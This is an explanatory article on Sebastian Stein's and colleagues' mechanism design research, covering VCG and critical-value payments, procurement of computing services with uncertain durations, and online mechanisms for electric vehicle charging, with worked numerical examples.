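# Sebastian Stein's research on mechanism design and incentives for self-interested agents

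## What problem does this research address, and what makes a mechanism truthful?

Sebastian Stein is a professor in Electronics and Computer Science at the University of Southampton. He works on mechanism design, the study of rules for allocating resources or tasks among parties who each want the best outcome for themselves and hold information that nobody else can easily check. These parties, called agents, may be people, firms or software programs. An agent is self-interested if it acts to increase its own benefit and will misreport its information when doing so benefits it. Stein's University of Southampton staff profile, *Professor Sebastian Stein*, lists electric vehicle charging, transport, crowdsourcing and cloud computing among the applications.

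Nearly all of this is joint work. Stein finished his doctorate at Southampton in 2008 under Nick Jennings and Terry Payne, according to his *CV*. From 2009 he worked with Jennings, Enrico Gerding, Alex Rogers and Kate Larson on how a program should buy computing services from providers that may lie about their speed or costs. In 2011 the Southampton group turned to electric vehicle charging, working with Valentin Robu and with Harvard's David Parkes. Parkes had already developed much of the theory of mechanisms that must act while agents come and go. *From Intelligent Agents to Trustworthy Human-Centred Multiagent Systems* (Divband Soorati, Gerding and colleagues, 2022), the group's survey of its own research, describes the charging work as an extension of his. A five-year, £1.4m fellowship, announced in the University of Southampton's *New Turing AI Fellow to put people at the heart of AI*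 (2020), moved Stein towards "citizen-centric" AI. He has published papers under that heading since 2023, several of them with Vahid Yazdanpanah.

### Drivers who share a transformer

In *Online Mechanism Design for Electric Vehicle Charging*, Gerding, Robu and colleagues start from two facts: a charging car can draw up to three times the maximum current of a typical home, and a street-level transformer serves 10 to 200 homes. If everyone on the street plugs in after work, the transformer cannot serve them all at once, so somebody has to decide who charges when.

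One answer is to charge more at peak hours, as some electricity companies already do. Drivers understand such prices easily, but the company fixes them in advance, so they take little account of what a local transformer can carry on a given evening. The other obvious answer is a central scheduler that asks owners when they need their cars and how far they will drive, then computes the best plan. The plan depends on truthful answers, but every owner has a reason to exaggerate. Gerding and colleagues point out that under a flat price per unit, an owner who claims an earlier departure or a longer trip gets preferential charging without paying more. Robu, Stein and colleagues make the same criticism of schedulers that rely on owners' unverified reports. If all the owners say they must leave at six, the scheduler can't identify the driver who really must, and that driver may be left with an empty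 battery.

### Types, reports and payments

An agent's *type* is its private information. A driver's type might consist of an arrival time, a departure time, the amount of electricity needed and the value of getting it. The agent's *report* is what it tells the system, which may differ from its type. A *mechanism* is a rule that turns everyone's reports into an allocation and a set of payments.

Parkes (2008), in *Computational Mechanism Design*, uses the standard measure of how well an agent does. If agent $i$ has value $v_i(a)$ for outcome $a$ and pays $p_i$, its utility is

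$$u_i = v_i(a) - p_i.$$

This formula assumes that agents are neutral about risk and have no budget limits. It does not fit a driver who would pay £9 for a charge but has only £3.

*Social welfare* is the sum of all the agents' values, minus any costs. Payments between them cancel out, because the operator receives what the driver pays. Welfare is the main measure in the charging papers, and Gerding and colleagues explicitly aim for efficient use of the network rather than profit for the seller.

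A mechanism is *truthful* (dominant-strategy incentive compatible) if reporting its true type is at least as good for an agent as any other report, whatever the others report. A weaker property, ex-post incentive compatibility, requires this only when the others also report truthfully. A mechanism is *individually rational* if an agent that reports truthfully does not lose by taking part. Some mechanisms guarantee this in every outcome, and others only on average.

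One reason to require honesty, rather than let agents shade their reports and then correct for it, is the revelation principle, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) explains in its background to that year's economics prize. Given any mechanism in which the agents have settled on strategies that none of them would change alone, a designer can build a second mechanism in which each agent reports its type and the mechanism plays the agent's old strategy for it. When agents report truthfully, the outcomes are identical, and honesty is each agent's best choice as long as the others are honest. A designer who considers only mechanisms that reward honesty can therefore, in theory, achieve anything that other mechanisms could, although Parkes warns that the principle does not account for the computation and communication a mechanism requires. Truthful mechanisms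 also have a practical benefit, because agents need not guess what the others will do.

Divband Soorati and colleagues in the Southampton group say that strict truthfulness is often too restrictive and typically unnecessary in practice. They point to a looser version in which an agent can gain only a little by lying.

### Two slots and three drivers

Suppose a street has two charging slots tonight and three drivers who want one each. Ann values a slot at £9, Ben at £6 and Cat at £4. The best allocation gives the slots to Ann and Ben, for a total welfare of £15.

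If slots are free and go to whoever reports the highest values, Cat can report £20 and take one. If Ben loses out, welfare falls to £13. Charging the winners what they reported doesn't solve the problem either. Ann would then want to report just over £4, because a higher report would only raise her payment, but she would have to guess Cat's report. Ben has to make the same guess, and if he reports £3.50, he loses his slot to Cat, who values it less.

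Instead, let the two highest reports win and let both winners pay the highest losing report, £4. Ann comes out £5 ahead, Ben £2 ahead, and Cat pays nothing and gets nothing. Now check every lie available to one driver while the other two stay honest:

| Driver | Honest report | Reporting more | Reporting less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann (£9) | Wins, pays £4, gains £5 | No change | No change down to £4; below that, no slot and no gain |
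| Ben (£6) | Wins, pays £4, gains £2 | No change | No change down to £4; below that, no slot and no gain |
| Cat (£4) | No slot, pays nothing | No change up to £6; above that, wins, pays £6 and is £2 worse off | No change |

The argument holds even if the other two drivers misreport, although the table assumes they are honest. Each driver faces a price equal to the lower of the other two reports. The driver's own report doesn't affect that price, only whether the driver buys at it. A driver who reports honestly buys exactly when the slot is worth more than the price.

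The guarantee covers only a driver acting alone. If Ann pays Cat £1 to stay out of the auction, the price drops to zero and Ann ends up £3 better off. Parkes's statement of truthfulness therefore assumes that agents do not collude.

### The VCG rule

The £4 price is a special case of the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, which William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed between 1961 and 1973. It picks the outcome with the highest reported welfare and charges each agent the loss that its presence causes to the others. Write $a^*$ for the best outcome with everyone present and $a_{-i}$ for the best outcome if agent $i$ had stayed away. Then

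$$p_i = \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(a_{-i}) - \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(a^*),$$

that is, the others' welfare without agent $i$, minus the others' welfare with agent $i$ present. Without Ann, Ben and Cat would both charge, for a welfare of £10; with her there, the two of them get £6 between them, so she pays £4. Ben pays £13 − £9 = £4. Cat changes nothing for anyone and pays zero.

To see why honesty is best in general, put the payment into the utility formula:

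$$u_i = \Big[v_i(a^*) + \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(a^*)\Big] - \sum_{j \neq i} v_j(a_{-i}).$$

The last term does not depend on agent $i$'s report. The bracket is total welfare, counted with agent $i$'s true value and the others' reported ones. Agent $i$ does best by reporting its true value, because the mechanism then chooses the outcome that maximises this total. The same expression shows when the mechanism is individually rational. An honest agent's utility is the best total with it present minus the best total without it, which cannot be negative as long as an extra participant never makes the best total worse. This condition normally holds in a market, though Parkes mentions an exception in which a robot's presence blocks the paths of other robots.

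The rule also works outside auctions. The textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* applies it to three people choosing a day to meet. Alice values Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday at 0, 8 and 10, and the best day for the group is Tuesday. She pays 3, because without her the other two would have picked Monday and been 3 better off, so she nets 5. If she understates her value for Tuesday to make the group choose Wednesday, her payment rises to 8 and she nets only 2.

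VCG does not balance its budget. The street has collected £8 from Ann and Ben. Suppose the organiser splits it equally among the three drivers. Cat then has a reason to report £5.90, because she still loses, but the price for the other two rises to £5.90 and her share of the takings rises from £2.67 to £3.93. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes this dilemma as the rule's main drawback, since sharing out a surplus destroys the incentive to be honest and throwing it away is wasteful.

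### Monotonic allocations and critical values

A second way to make a mechanism truthful applies when each agent has a single value for getting what it needs. Most of the charging work uses some version of it. For example, in *A Model-Based Online Mechanism with Pre-Commitment*, Stein, Gerding and colleagues (2012) assume that a driver who needs a certain amount of electricity by departure gets the full value from that amount, no value from less and no extra value from more.

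This approach requires the allocation to be *monotonic*, which means that a winning agent would still win with a higher value, a smaller need or more patience. It also requires each winner to pay its *critical value*, the lowest value it could have reported and still won. Losers pay nothing. Ann and Ben each have a critical value of £4, so both approaches give the same price in this example.

As before, a winner's payment does not depend on the value it reported, so reporting a different value either changes nothing or makes it lose. A loser's true value is below its critical value, so if it reported enough to win, it would pay more than the win is worth. Claiming to need more electricity or to be in more of a hurry does not help either, because under a monotonic allocation a more demanding request never has a lower critical value. However, monotonicity is easy to break by accident. For example,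 a scheduler breaks it by making patient drivers wait and then running out of power, since those drivers would have won by claiming to be in a rush.

This second route doesn't ask for the best allocation, only for a monotonic one. That turns out to matter a great deal.

### When the best allocation is out of reach

VCG requires finding the outcome with the highest welfare, which is easy with two slots and three drivers. Stein and colleagues note in the charging paper that the problem is NP-hard with many cars, different deadlines and a supply that varies through the night, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. The natural response is to use a fast approximate method and keep the VCG payment formula.

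Parkes shows how this goes wrong with two items, A and B. One bidder wants A and values it at 10, a second wants both items together and values the pair at 19, and a third wants B and values it at 8. A greedy method ranks the bids by value per item (10, 9.5 and 8) and accepts each one that still fits. It gives A to the first bidder and B to the third, for a total welfare of 18, when the best possible is 19. If the VCG formula uses the greedy method to work out what would have happened without each bidder, the first bidder pays 19 − 8 = 11 for an item it values at 10, which violates individual rationality. The mechanism is also not truthful, because the second bidder can report 30, win both items, pay 18 and gain 1.

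That lie raises welfare from 18 to 19. *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms* (Nisan and Ronen, 2007) explains why. VCG payments still tie each agent's utility to total welfare, so the only reason to lie is to help a weak algorithm find a better answer. But when agents all try to correct the algorithm at once, each guessing what the others will report, they can easily make the result worse. The problem also extends beyond this greedy algorithm. For auctions in which agents bid on bundles of items, Nisan and Ronen prove that VCG payments combined with a suboptimal algorithm are truthful only if the algorithm sometimes does something plainly unreasonable, such as withholding an item from the only agent that wants it.

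Charging each winner its critical value makes the greedy method truthful in Parkes's example. The first bidder pays 9.5, the least that keeps it at the top of the ranking, and the third pays nothing. The second would have to pay 20 to win a pair worth 19, so it has no reason to try. Welfare stays at 18, one unit below the optimum. But this approach depends on each agent having a single value for getting what it needs. For agents with richer preferences, VCG is essentially the only general method known.

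### When the facts do not exist yet

The other difficulty is that the VCG formula needs information that nobody has at the moment of decision, which a faster computer would not fix. Some of this information concerns how well agents will perform. The proof above relies on each agent's value depending only on its own type. But when a customer pays for a computation with a deadline, the value of hiring a provider depends on how fast that provider turns out to be. In *Algorithms and mechanisms for procuring services with uncertain durations using redundancy*, Stein, Gerding and colleagues (2011) study providers that may exaggerate their speed to win customers, and whose finishing times are uncertain when the work begins. A payment calculated in advance from a provider's claimed speed would reward it for welfare that may never result.

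The rest of the problem concerns agents who have not yet arrived. In *Online Mechanisms*, Parkes (2007) imagines an ice-cream seller who can make one cone an hour, which melts if she doesn't sell it. Two buyers arrive in the first hour and are willing to wait until the second; they value a cone at 100 and 80. A third, who values one at 60, arrives in the second hour. Suppose the seller runs a second-price auction each hour, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If everyone is honest, the first buyer pays 80 in the first hour and the second buyer pays 60 in the next. But the first buyer can pay less by waiting until the second hour to bid. The second buyer, as the only bidder, then gets the first cone for nothing, and the first buyer gets the next one for 60.

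If the seller had known all three types at the start, VCG would have charged both winners 60, by the same arithmetic as for Ann, Ben and Cat, and there would have been no point in waiting. In the first hour, though, she doesn't know that the third buyer exists. She could delay billing until the buyers leave, as Gerding and colleagues delay drivers' payments until they unplug. But the allocation cannot wait, because in their model electricity left unallocated in one period can't be used by drivers in the next.

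## How can providers be made honest when nobody knows how long a task will take?

Stein and colleagues use an example in their 2011 paper to show why a buyer might hire several providers for the same job. A graphic designer has 60 minutes to render an image for a board meeting. The image is worth $100 to her if it is ready in time and nothing otherwise. She can use any of three office PCs, which each cost $0.60 per job and take two hours on average, or an outside mainframe, which costs $60 and takes a minute and a half on average. Actual times vary a lot, so a single PC has a 39% chance of finishing in time and gives her an expected gain of $38.75. The mainframe almost never misses the deadline, but after its fee she expects to gain only $40.

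If she instead starts all three PCs at once and calls the mainframe only if none has finished after 54.5 minutes, her expected gain rises to $82.27. A PC finishes before then about three times in four, so she doesn't pay the $60. The image is still ready in time in more than 99% of all cases.

This plan depends on each PC being slow for its own reasons, such as other people's jobs running on it. If the uncertainty comes from the image itself, all three PCs take equally long and the extra two don't help. The best plan is then to start one PC, then the mainframe after 52 minutes, for an expected gain of $60.02.

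In general, if the task is worth $V$ when someone finishes it by the deadline $D$, and provider $i$ incurs a cost $c_i$ once the buyer calls it, the expected welfare of a plan is

$$w = V \cdot \Pr(\text{done by } D) - \sum_i c_i \cdot \Pr(\text{buyer calls } i).$$

In simulations, Stein and colleagues compared the best plan with hiring the single provider that looked best on its own. When finishing times were independent, redundancy raised welfare by more than 40% on average. The largest gain, 130%, came with a valuable task, a short deadline and 50 available providers. In that setting, hiring one provider achieved 36% of the task's value, while the best plan achieved 83%, typically by calling seven or eight providers. With perfectly correlated times, the same experiments showed no gain, but a gain of up to 27% appeared when most tasks were easy and the rest very hard, because a cheap provider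 could complete the easy ones before the buyer called a fast provider.

Finding the best plan is hard because the buyer must choose the providers, their order and their starting times. With 12 providers there are 1.3 billion possible orderings, and checking them all took a laptop 3.3 hours. A search that rules out orderings early when they can't be the best took about two seconds, but it becomes impractical beyond a few dozen providers. A greedy method, which keeps adding, removing or swapping providers as long as the change improves the plan, can handle thousands of providers.

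### When only the costs are private

The designer knew every provider's cost and speed. Now suppose a buyer knows the speeds, perhaps from past dealings or a reputation system, but has to ask providers for their costs. Under the VCG rule from the previous section, each provider still does best by reporting its cost honestly, whatever the others report. But a problem arises after the buyer has fixed the payments.

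Stein and colleagues show this with a task worth 10 and two providers that each have a cost of 5. Provider 1 succeeds with probability 0.9 and provider 2 with probability 0.8. The best plan is to call provider 1 and then, only if it fails, provider 2. Someone completes the task with probability 0.98, so expected welfare is 9.8 − 5 − 0.1 × 5 = 4.3. It would be 3 without provider 1 and 4 without provider 2.

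Each provider receives the welfare of the plan, leaving out its own cost, minus the welfare that the others could achieve without it. That gives 9.3 − 3 = 6.3 for provider 1 and 4.8 − 4 = 0.8 for provider 2. Provider 2 has only a 10% chance of having to work, so its expected cost is 0.5 and its expected gain is 0.3. But if provider 1 fails, provider 2 must spend 5 to receive 0.8, a loss of 4.2. It would rather give up the 0.8 and walk away when the buyer needs it. The buyer could demand a deposit, but that might discourage providers from taking part.

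The paper's first fix is uniform pricing. The buyer announces a number $k$ in advance, shortlists the $k$ providers with the lowest reported costs, and pays the next-lowest reported cost to each one it calls. Suppose that four providers report costs of 2, 3, 5 and 9, and $k$ is 2. The first two make the shortlist, and each receives 5 if the buyer calls it. The buyer also plans as though both had a cost of 5, so a provider's report affects only whether it makes the shortlist, not its place in the queue. The provider with a cost of 5 could get in by reporting 1, but the price would then be 3 and it would lose 2 whenever it worked. An honest provider on the shortlist never loses money, because it incurs a cost only when the buyer calls it, and the price then covers that cost.

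Uniform pricing loses some welfare because providers are shortlisted without regard to speed. If the only fast provider is the one with a cost of 9, the buyer cannot hire it. The choice of $k$ also matters. In one simulated setting, $k = 3$ was the best choice for the buyer and achieved 83% of the optimum, but in another it achieved only 58%. With a well-chosen $k$, average welfare was about 94% of the best possible, but choosing $k$ well requires some idea of providers' likely costs.

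Two other schemes do not need $k$. In the pairing scheme, the buyer pairs providers at random, shortlists the cheaper of each pair and, if it calls that provider, pays it the other's reported cost. In the halving scheme, the buyer pairs up only half of the providers and treats the other half as one group. The cheapest provider in that group joins the shortlist at the second-cheapest's reported cost. As with uniform pricing, both schemes are truthful because the groups are random and each provider's price depends on another provider's report. They achieved 87% and 88% of the best possible welfare, respectively. Part of the loss comes from discarding half or more of the providers without considering their speeds.

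Unlike VCG, all these schemes let the buyer use the fast greedy method without giving providers a reason to lie, because a provider's report can't influence the plan once that provider is on the shortlist. Stein, Gerding and colleagues had already proposed mechanisms for private costs in 2009, in *Flexible Procurement of Services with Uncertain Durations using Redundancy*. Their results were similar, with 95% efficiency with prior knowledge of costs and 86% without it.

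### When the speeds are private too

None of these schemes requires providers to report how fast they are. If the buyer has to ask, VCG payments fixed in advance don't keep providers honest. In the example, if provider 1 claims a success chance of 0.99 instead of 0.9, the plan and its cost stay the same. But the others now appear to benefit more from provider 1's presence, so its payment rises from 6.3 to 6.93 at no cost to provider 1.

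Stein and colleagues cite Jehiel and Moldovanu's result that, in general, when one agent's private information affects what the outcome is worth to others, no mechanism can both maximise welfare and make honesty best whatever the others report. Stein's team chose to maximise welfare and accept a weaker form of truthfulness.

Their solution, the execution-contingent VCG mechanism, first appeared in 2010, when Gerding, Stein and colleagues, in *Scalable Mechanism Design for the Procurement of Services with Uncertain Durations*, presented it for the same problem. The buyer still chooses the plan from the reports, but calculates the payments only after the event. Provider $i$ receives

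$$\tau_i = V \cdot [\text{done by } D] - \sum_{j \text{ called},\, j \neq i} c_j - w_{-i},$$

where the square bracket is 1 if someone met the deadline and 0 otherwise, the $c_j$ are reported costs, and $w_{-i}$ is the expected welfare of the best plan without provider $i$. The payment therefore depends on whether the task was finished in time and on who had to work, though not on the exact finishing time. For the two providers in the example, the formula gives:

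| What happens | Chance | Payment to 1 | Payment to 2 | Net for 1 | Net for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider 1 succeeds | 90% | 7 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Provider 1 fails, 2 succeeds | 8% | 2 | 1 | −3 | −4 |
| Both fail | 2% | −8 | −9 | −13 | −14 |

On average the providers still receive 6.3 and 0.8, and gain 1.3 and 0.3. But provider 1 can no longer raise its payment by claiming 0.99, because the payment depends on how often it really succeeds. As under ordinary VCG, each provider's gain is total welfare minus a term it can't influence, but here total welfare is the welfare that actually resulted. If the others are honest, a provider does best on average by being honest too, because the buyer then finds the best plan.

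Provider 2 can still lose money, and more than before. Once provider 1 has failed, provider 2 expects to lose 6 by doing the work, but if it refuses, the task fails and it owes 9. Gerding and colleagues therefore conclude that providers no longer gain by walking away and that the buyer needs no separate deposit or fine. The payment rule already includes the penalty, but someone has to be able to collect it. A provider that could disappear without paying would prefer losing nothing to losing 6.

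In the table, the buyer nets 2 when provider 1 succeeds but 17 when both providers fail, because both then pay it. Stein and colleagues assume that only the providers are strategic and that a successful result is easy to verify. A real buyer would be tempted to call a good result a failure, so the providers would need some independent check.

### Why honesty now depends on the others

The mechanism is only ex-post incentive compatible, so honesty is guaranteed to be a provider's best choice only if the others are honest too. Stein and colleagues show this by changing one detail of the example, so that provider 1 has no chance of finishing in time but still claims a 0.9 chance. The buyer calls it first, it fails, and provider 2 has to work every time instead of one time in ten. An honest provider 2 then has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 10 − 5 − 5 − 4 = −6. It would do better to report a cost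 of 10, which would keep it out of the plan and leave it with zero.

The same formula punishes provider 1 for its lie, giving it an expected result of 0.8 × 10 − 5 − 5 − 3 = −5, when honesty would have given it zero. So provider 2 needn't fear a rival that understands the rules and is trying to make money, though it does have to fear one that overestimates its own speed or wants to do damage. The guarantee is still stronger than one that holds only on average over the others' possible costs and speeds. If everyone else is honest, a provider needs no beliefs about those costs or speeds, and it wouldn't want to change its report after learning them.

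The averages below, taken over the simulated markets, compare the mechanisms for private costs with the execution-contingent mechanism. Both percentages are relative to the best welfare possible with full information.

| Mechanism | Private information | When honesty is best | Can an honest provider lose money? | Welfare | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform pricing, best $k$ | Costs | Always | No | 94% | 86% |
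| Pairing | Costs | Always | No | 87% | 77% |
| Halving | Costs | Always | No | 88% | 77% |
| Execution-contingent VCG | Costs and speeds | If the others are honest | Yes | 100% | 86% |

The buyer does poorly under execution-contingent VCG when there are few providers, because each is hard to replace and earns a high payment. For markets of 13 or more providers, the figures in the last row come from the greedy planner. The mechanism is not truthful with that planner, so those figures show what would happen if providers were honest anyway.

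### Fast planning without new reasons to lie

Gerding and colleagues used an idea from Nisan and Ronen to keep the mechanism truthful in large markets. Before seeing any reports, the buyer limits the plans it will consider, for example to those with at most four providers. It then finds the best plan within that limit, rather than searching all plans imperfectly. Providers then have no reason to lie, because no false report can lead the buyer to a better permitted plan than honest reports would.

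For a fixed limit, the computing time grows only polynomially with the number of providers, but the welfare loss can in theory be arbitrarily large. If providers cost nothing and each has a tiny chance of success, the buyer should call all of them, and a limit of four loses nearly all the welfare. The loss is much smaller with realistic costs. In the 2010 simulations, a limit of two achieved at least 97% of the best possible welfare on an ordinary task. An urgent, valuable task needed a limit of seven to reach 97% in every market size tested. In the 2011 experiments with 50 providers, a limit of two or three came close to the optimum in most settings, and four gave over 90% in the hardest. Raising the limit from six to seven increased the computing time there from six seconds to 45.

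### A better payment rule for private costs

Jennings later returned to the problem with two colleagues at Aston University. In *Optimal Auction Design for the Gradual Procurement of Strategic Service Provider Agents*, Farhadi, Chli and Jennings (2021) objected that VCG-based mechanisms, including the execution-contingent one, can leave honest providers with a loss and take too long to compute. The journal version, *Optimal and Efficient Auctions for the Gradual Procurement of Strategic Service Provider* (2023), avoids both problems, but only for private costs, and it assumes that everyone knows how the providers' finishing times are distributed.

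Their starting point is that a provider in such a plan doesn't simply win or lose. A higher reported cost may move it later in the queue, where the buyer is less likely to need it. Let $P_i(b)$ be the probability that the buyer calls provider $i$ when it reports a cost of $b$, given the others' reports. When the buyer calls it, the provider receives

$$\pi_i = b_i + \int_{b_i}^{c_{\max}} \frac{P_i(x)}{P_i(b_i)}\,dx,$$

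where $c_{\max}$ is the highest possible cost. If a provider either worked for certain or not at all, the ratio would be 1 up to some cut-off and 0 beyond it. The payment would then be the cut-off, which is the critical value of the previous section seen from the seller's side.

The rule fixes the problem in the example that began with provider 2 at −4.2. If provider 2 reports a cost between 4.44 and 8, it is second in the best plan and has a 10% chance of being needed. If it reports more than 8, the buyer does better without it. Its true cost is 5, so it receives 5 + 3 = 8, but only if the buyer calls it. Its average payment is still 0.8 and its average gain still 0.3, but it now gains 3 when it works, so it has no reason to walk away. Provider 1 still receives 6.3. Each provider does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others report, and the buyer keeps the best plan instead of excluding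 half the market.

Farhadi and colleagues also prove that the rule stays truthful with a greedy planner, because reporting a higher cost never makes a provider more likely to be called. In their tests, the greedy version reduced the buyer's gain by less than 1% on average and by about 12% in the worst case. A buyer that cares more about its own gain than about welfare can use the same rule, but plans with costs inflated to allow for what it will pay to keep providers honest. This requires knowing how providers' costs are distributed.

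In simulations, the new auction achieved up to 137% more welfare than the pairing scheme. That figure is the largest gap for an urgent, valuable task, whereas the 87% for pairing is an average over many markets. Faster providers also cost more in most of the later simulations, while Stein and colleagues drew cost and speed independently. Discarding half the providers does the most harm when there are few of them.

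The later experiments also separate the benefit of hiring several providers from the benefit of hiring them gradually. For urgent tasks, the best plan gave the buyer 27% to 37% more than the best auction for a single provider, but at most 2% more than hiring the right group all at once. With a longer deadline, the advantage of gradual hiring rose to 5%. Most of the gain on urgent tasks therefore comes from hiring several providers, and a buyer that finds staggered contracts awkward loses little by hiring them all at once.

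## How can drivers be made honest when they arrive over time?

Like the ice-cream seller, a street's charging system needs an online mechanism, which makes decisions without information about who will arrive later. Its benchmark is the offline optimum, the best possible allocation if all future arrivals were known.

Drivers who arrive over time can also lie about when their cars are available, but they can only understate it. A driver can plug in after she gets home or unplug before she needs the car, but she can't claim to be at home when she is out, because the car has to be connected. The Southampton group's two main charging mechanisms both depend on this limit. Under either one, a longer stay never makes a driver worse off, so a driver who could invent extra hours would often gain by doing so.

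### Hybrid cars, which gain from every unit

Gerding and colleagues' 2011 mechanism is for plug-in hybrids. Each unit of electricity saves petrol, but the first units are worth more because the driver is more likely to use them. Robu, Gerding and colleagues used one trial car's journeys to calculate, in *An Online Mechanism for Multi-Unit Demand* (2013), that the first 3 kWh was worth 67p to the owner and the seventh 3 kWh less than 4p. The critical-value method assumes that each driver has a single value, so it doesn't apply directly when the value falls with each unit.

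Suppose a street can charge one car an hour. Dee is at home for two hours and values her first unit at £10 and her second at £4. Ed is there only in the first hour and values a unit at £5. Flo is there only in the second hour and values a unit at £2. The simplest rule serves whoever has the highest value each hour. Dee gets both units, because she values the first more than Ed does and the second more than Flo does.

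Gerding and colleagues show that no payments can make this rule truthful. One unit can cost Dee at most £2, because a driver who valued a single unit at slightly more than £2 would win the second hour and must not lose money. Two units must cost at least £7. If they cost less, a driver who valued both units at just under £5 each would gain by overbidding to win both hours instead of only the second. At these prices, Dee gains £7 from two units and £8 from one, so she does better by pretending that she wants only one.

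The solution starts with a list of prices for Dee. For each hour that she is connected, the system works out the lowest value that it would have served if she had never arrived, which is £5 in the first hour and £2 in the second. It sorts these values from lowest to highest, so her first unit costs £2 and her second costs £5. The second unit is worth only £4 to her, so the system withholds it or takes it back, which Gerding and colleagues call burning. Dee keeps one unit, pays £2 and gains £8, as much as she could have gained by lying.

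The burned electricity returns to the grid for other uses, but no driver benefits from it. Flo can't have it because her price for that hour is £4, the value she would have to beat. Burning therefore reduces the total value of the charging from £14 to £10.

The proof of truthfulness has three steps:

- **Values.** Dee's price list depends only on the other drivers' reports. Prices rise along the list while her values fall, so they cross at most once. The system leaves her with the units that are worth at least their price, which is the choice she would make herself. Any lie that changes the number of units either adds one that costs more than it is worth or removes one that is worth its price.
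- **Enough units to begin with.** Burning can correct an allocation that is too large but not one that is too small. If Dee's third unit is worth its price, for example, there were at least three hours in which she could outbid the rival she would displace. The highest-value rule therefore gives her at least three units.
- **Times.** Plugging in late or leaving early only removes numbers from the list, which can't make any remaining place on it cheaper. If Dee connects only for the first hour, she pays £5 for her one unit instead of £2.

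### When to burn

The system can burn a unit immediately, by leaving it unallocated, or discharge the battery when the driver leaves. The timing matters because prices may fall before the driver leaves. Suppose Dee and Flo both stay for a third hour and nobody else arrives.

| | Immediate burning | Burning on departure |
|---|---|---|
| Hour 1 | Dee charges | Dee charges |
| Hour 2 | Dee wins, but the system burns the unit | Dee charges |
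| Hour 3 | Dee charges | Flo charges |
| Payments | Dee £2, Flo nothing | Dee £2, Flo nothing |
| Total value | £14 | £16 |

In the second hour, Dee's second unit still has a price of £5. In the third hour, her list of prices becomes £0, £2 and £5, because without Dee, Flo would already have charged and nobody would want the third unit. Dee can now afford a second unit. Under immediate burning, she has to win that unit again, which leaves Flo with nothing. Under burning on departure, she already has it, and the system has nothing to take back when she leaves.

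Robu and colleagues prove that burning on departure always achieves at least half of the offline optimum and never removes more than half of a driver's units. Immediate burning has no such guarantee, and they construct a case in which a very patient driver wins unit after unit but keeps almost none of them. Immediate burning is also slow to compute, because each driver's prices depend on what the system would have burned without her. In the worst case, the system has to rerun the market for every possible subset of drivers.

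However, burning on departure requires equipment that can drain a battery quickly. A driver could unplug before the extra units are burned, but she would then pay more for them than they are worth to her.

Gerding and colleagues simulated both versions using early 2010 data from a UK trial of 25 electric cars. The transformer could charge only a couple of cars at once in a neighbourhood of 30 homes, and up to 16 in one of 200. The mechanism achieved at least 95% of the benchmark, which was the offline optimum for up to 30 cars and a scheduling rule that assumes honest drivers for larger numbers. Burning on departure typically removed 1% to 2% of units.

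They also compared their mechanism with a fixed price, which is truthful if the system chooses at random among the drivers willing to pay. Their mechanism did almost 10% better in the small neighbourhood and up to 5% better in the large one. The comparison gave the fixed price an advantage, because they tested every price in steps of a penny and kept the best. A real operator would have to know a lot about demand to find that price.

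Robu and colleagues found a lower figure in a larger set of trial data, with 56 cars and 4,302 journeys, where both versions achieved about 90% of the optimum. Some of the loss comes from serving the driver with the highest value first, even when that driver could wait and another could not. In the two-hour example, charging Ed first and Dee second would have been worth £15.

Robu and colleagues also measured how much a driver could gain by lying if the system never burned units. In simulations based on trial data, the average gain with perfect hindsight about prices was at most 3%, although it reached 30% among the drivers who could gain. In a simulation with artificial data and scarce supply, burning reduced welfare from about 99% of the optimum to 95% or 96%. An operator that can't burn units might therefore accept a small incentive to lie. But the gains were calculated for one driver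 lying while the rest are honest, so they don't show how much welfare would fall if many drivers lied.

### Pure electric cars, which need a full amount

Stein and colleagues published a mechanism for fully electric cars in 2012. Each driver places a single value on receiving the full amount of charge, so critical-value payments work again as long as the allocation is monotonic. The difficulty is that drivers who are willing to wait longer may do worse as a result.

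Suppose again that a street can charge one car an hour. Gus has to leave after the first hour and values his charge at £1. Hana can stay for two hours and values hers at £100. If no other drivers are expected, the scheduler charges Gus in the first hour and schedules Hana for the second. Then Ian arrives, who can stay only for the second hour and values his charge at £200. The scheduler gives him that hour and Hana gets nothing. If she had claimed she had to leave after the first hour, she would have beaten Gus, paid £1 and gained £99.

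An earlier remedy, called ironing, cancels any allocation of electricity that a driver might have won through such a lie. It would stop Hana from pretending to be in a hurry, but it would also deny electricity to a driver who really was in a hurry, and that electricity would go to waste. Checking every possible lie also takes a lot of computing time.

Stein and colleagues instead reward patience, using what they call pre-commitment. Once the system selects a driver, it promises her the full amount by her departure time but doesn't fix when or how fast she will charge. In the example, both Gus and Hana get a promise at the start. Hana would have got one whatever value she reported, because there was room for both, so her critical value is zero. She now gains £100 by being honest and would still gain only £99 by pretending to be in a hurry.

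To keep its promise to Hana, the system has to turn Ian away, which leaves welfare at £101. Breaking the promise would have raised welfare to £201. With perfect foresight, the system would have rejected Gus, charged Hana's car first and reached £300.

### Deciding whom to promise

Because the system can't withdraw a promise, it has to account for drivers who might arrive later. Gerding and colleagues' mechanism for hybrids is model-free, meaning it uses no forecast of future arrivals. The mechanism for pure electric cars is model-based. It uses past data to generate possible futures, 20 in the experiments, each with its own imaginary drivers.

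For each real driver without a promise, the system computes a schedule for each of these futures, always including the drivers who already have promises. If she gets her charge in at least half of the schedules, the system promises it to her. It considers drivers one at a time, in order of value per unit of electricity, and starts again after each promise. A more patient driver fits into at least as many schedules, so pretending to be in a hurry can't get her into more of them.

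However, this vote could give drivers a reason to plug in late. Suppose many of the futures include a high-value driver who arrives at eight o'clock. If eight o'clock passes and nobody comes, the system removes that imaginary driver, and a real driver who was losing the vote may now win it. If the system held the vote only when a car arrived, the real driver could gain by plugging in just after eight. The system therefore repeats the vote whenever an imaginary driver was due. At these re-evaluation points, a driver who is already connected gets any promise she could have got by waiting.

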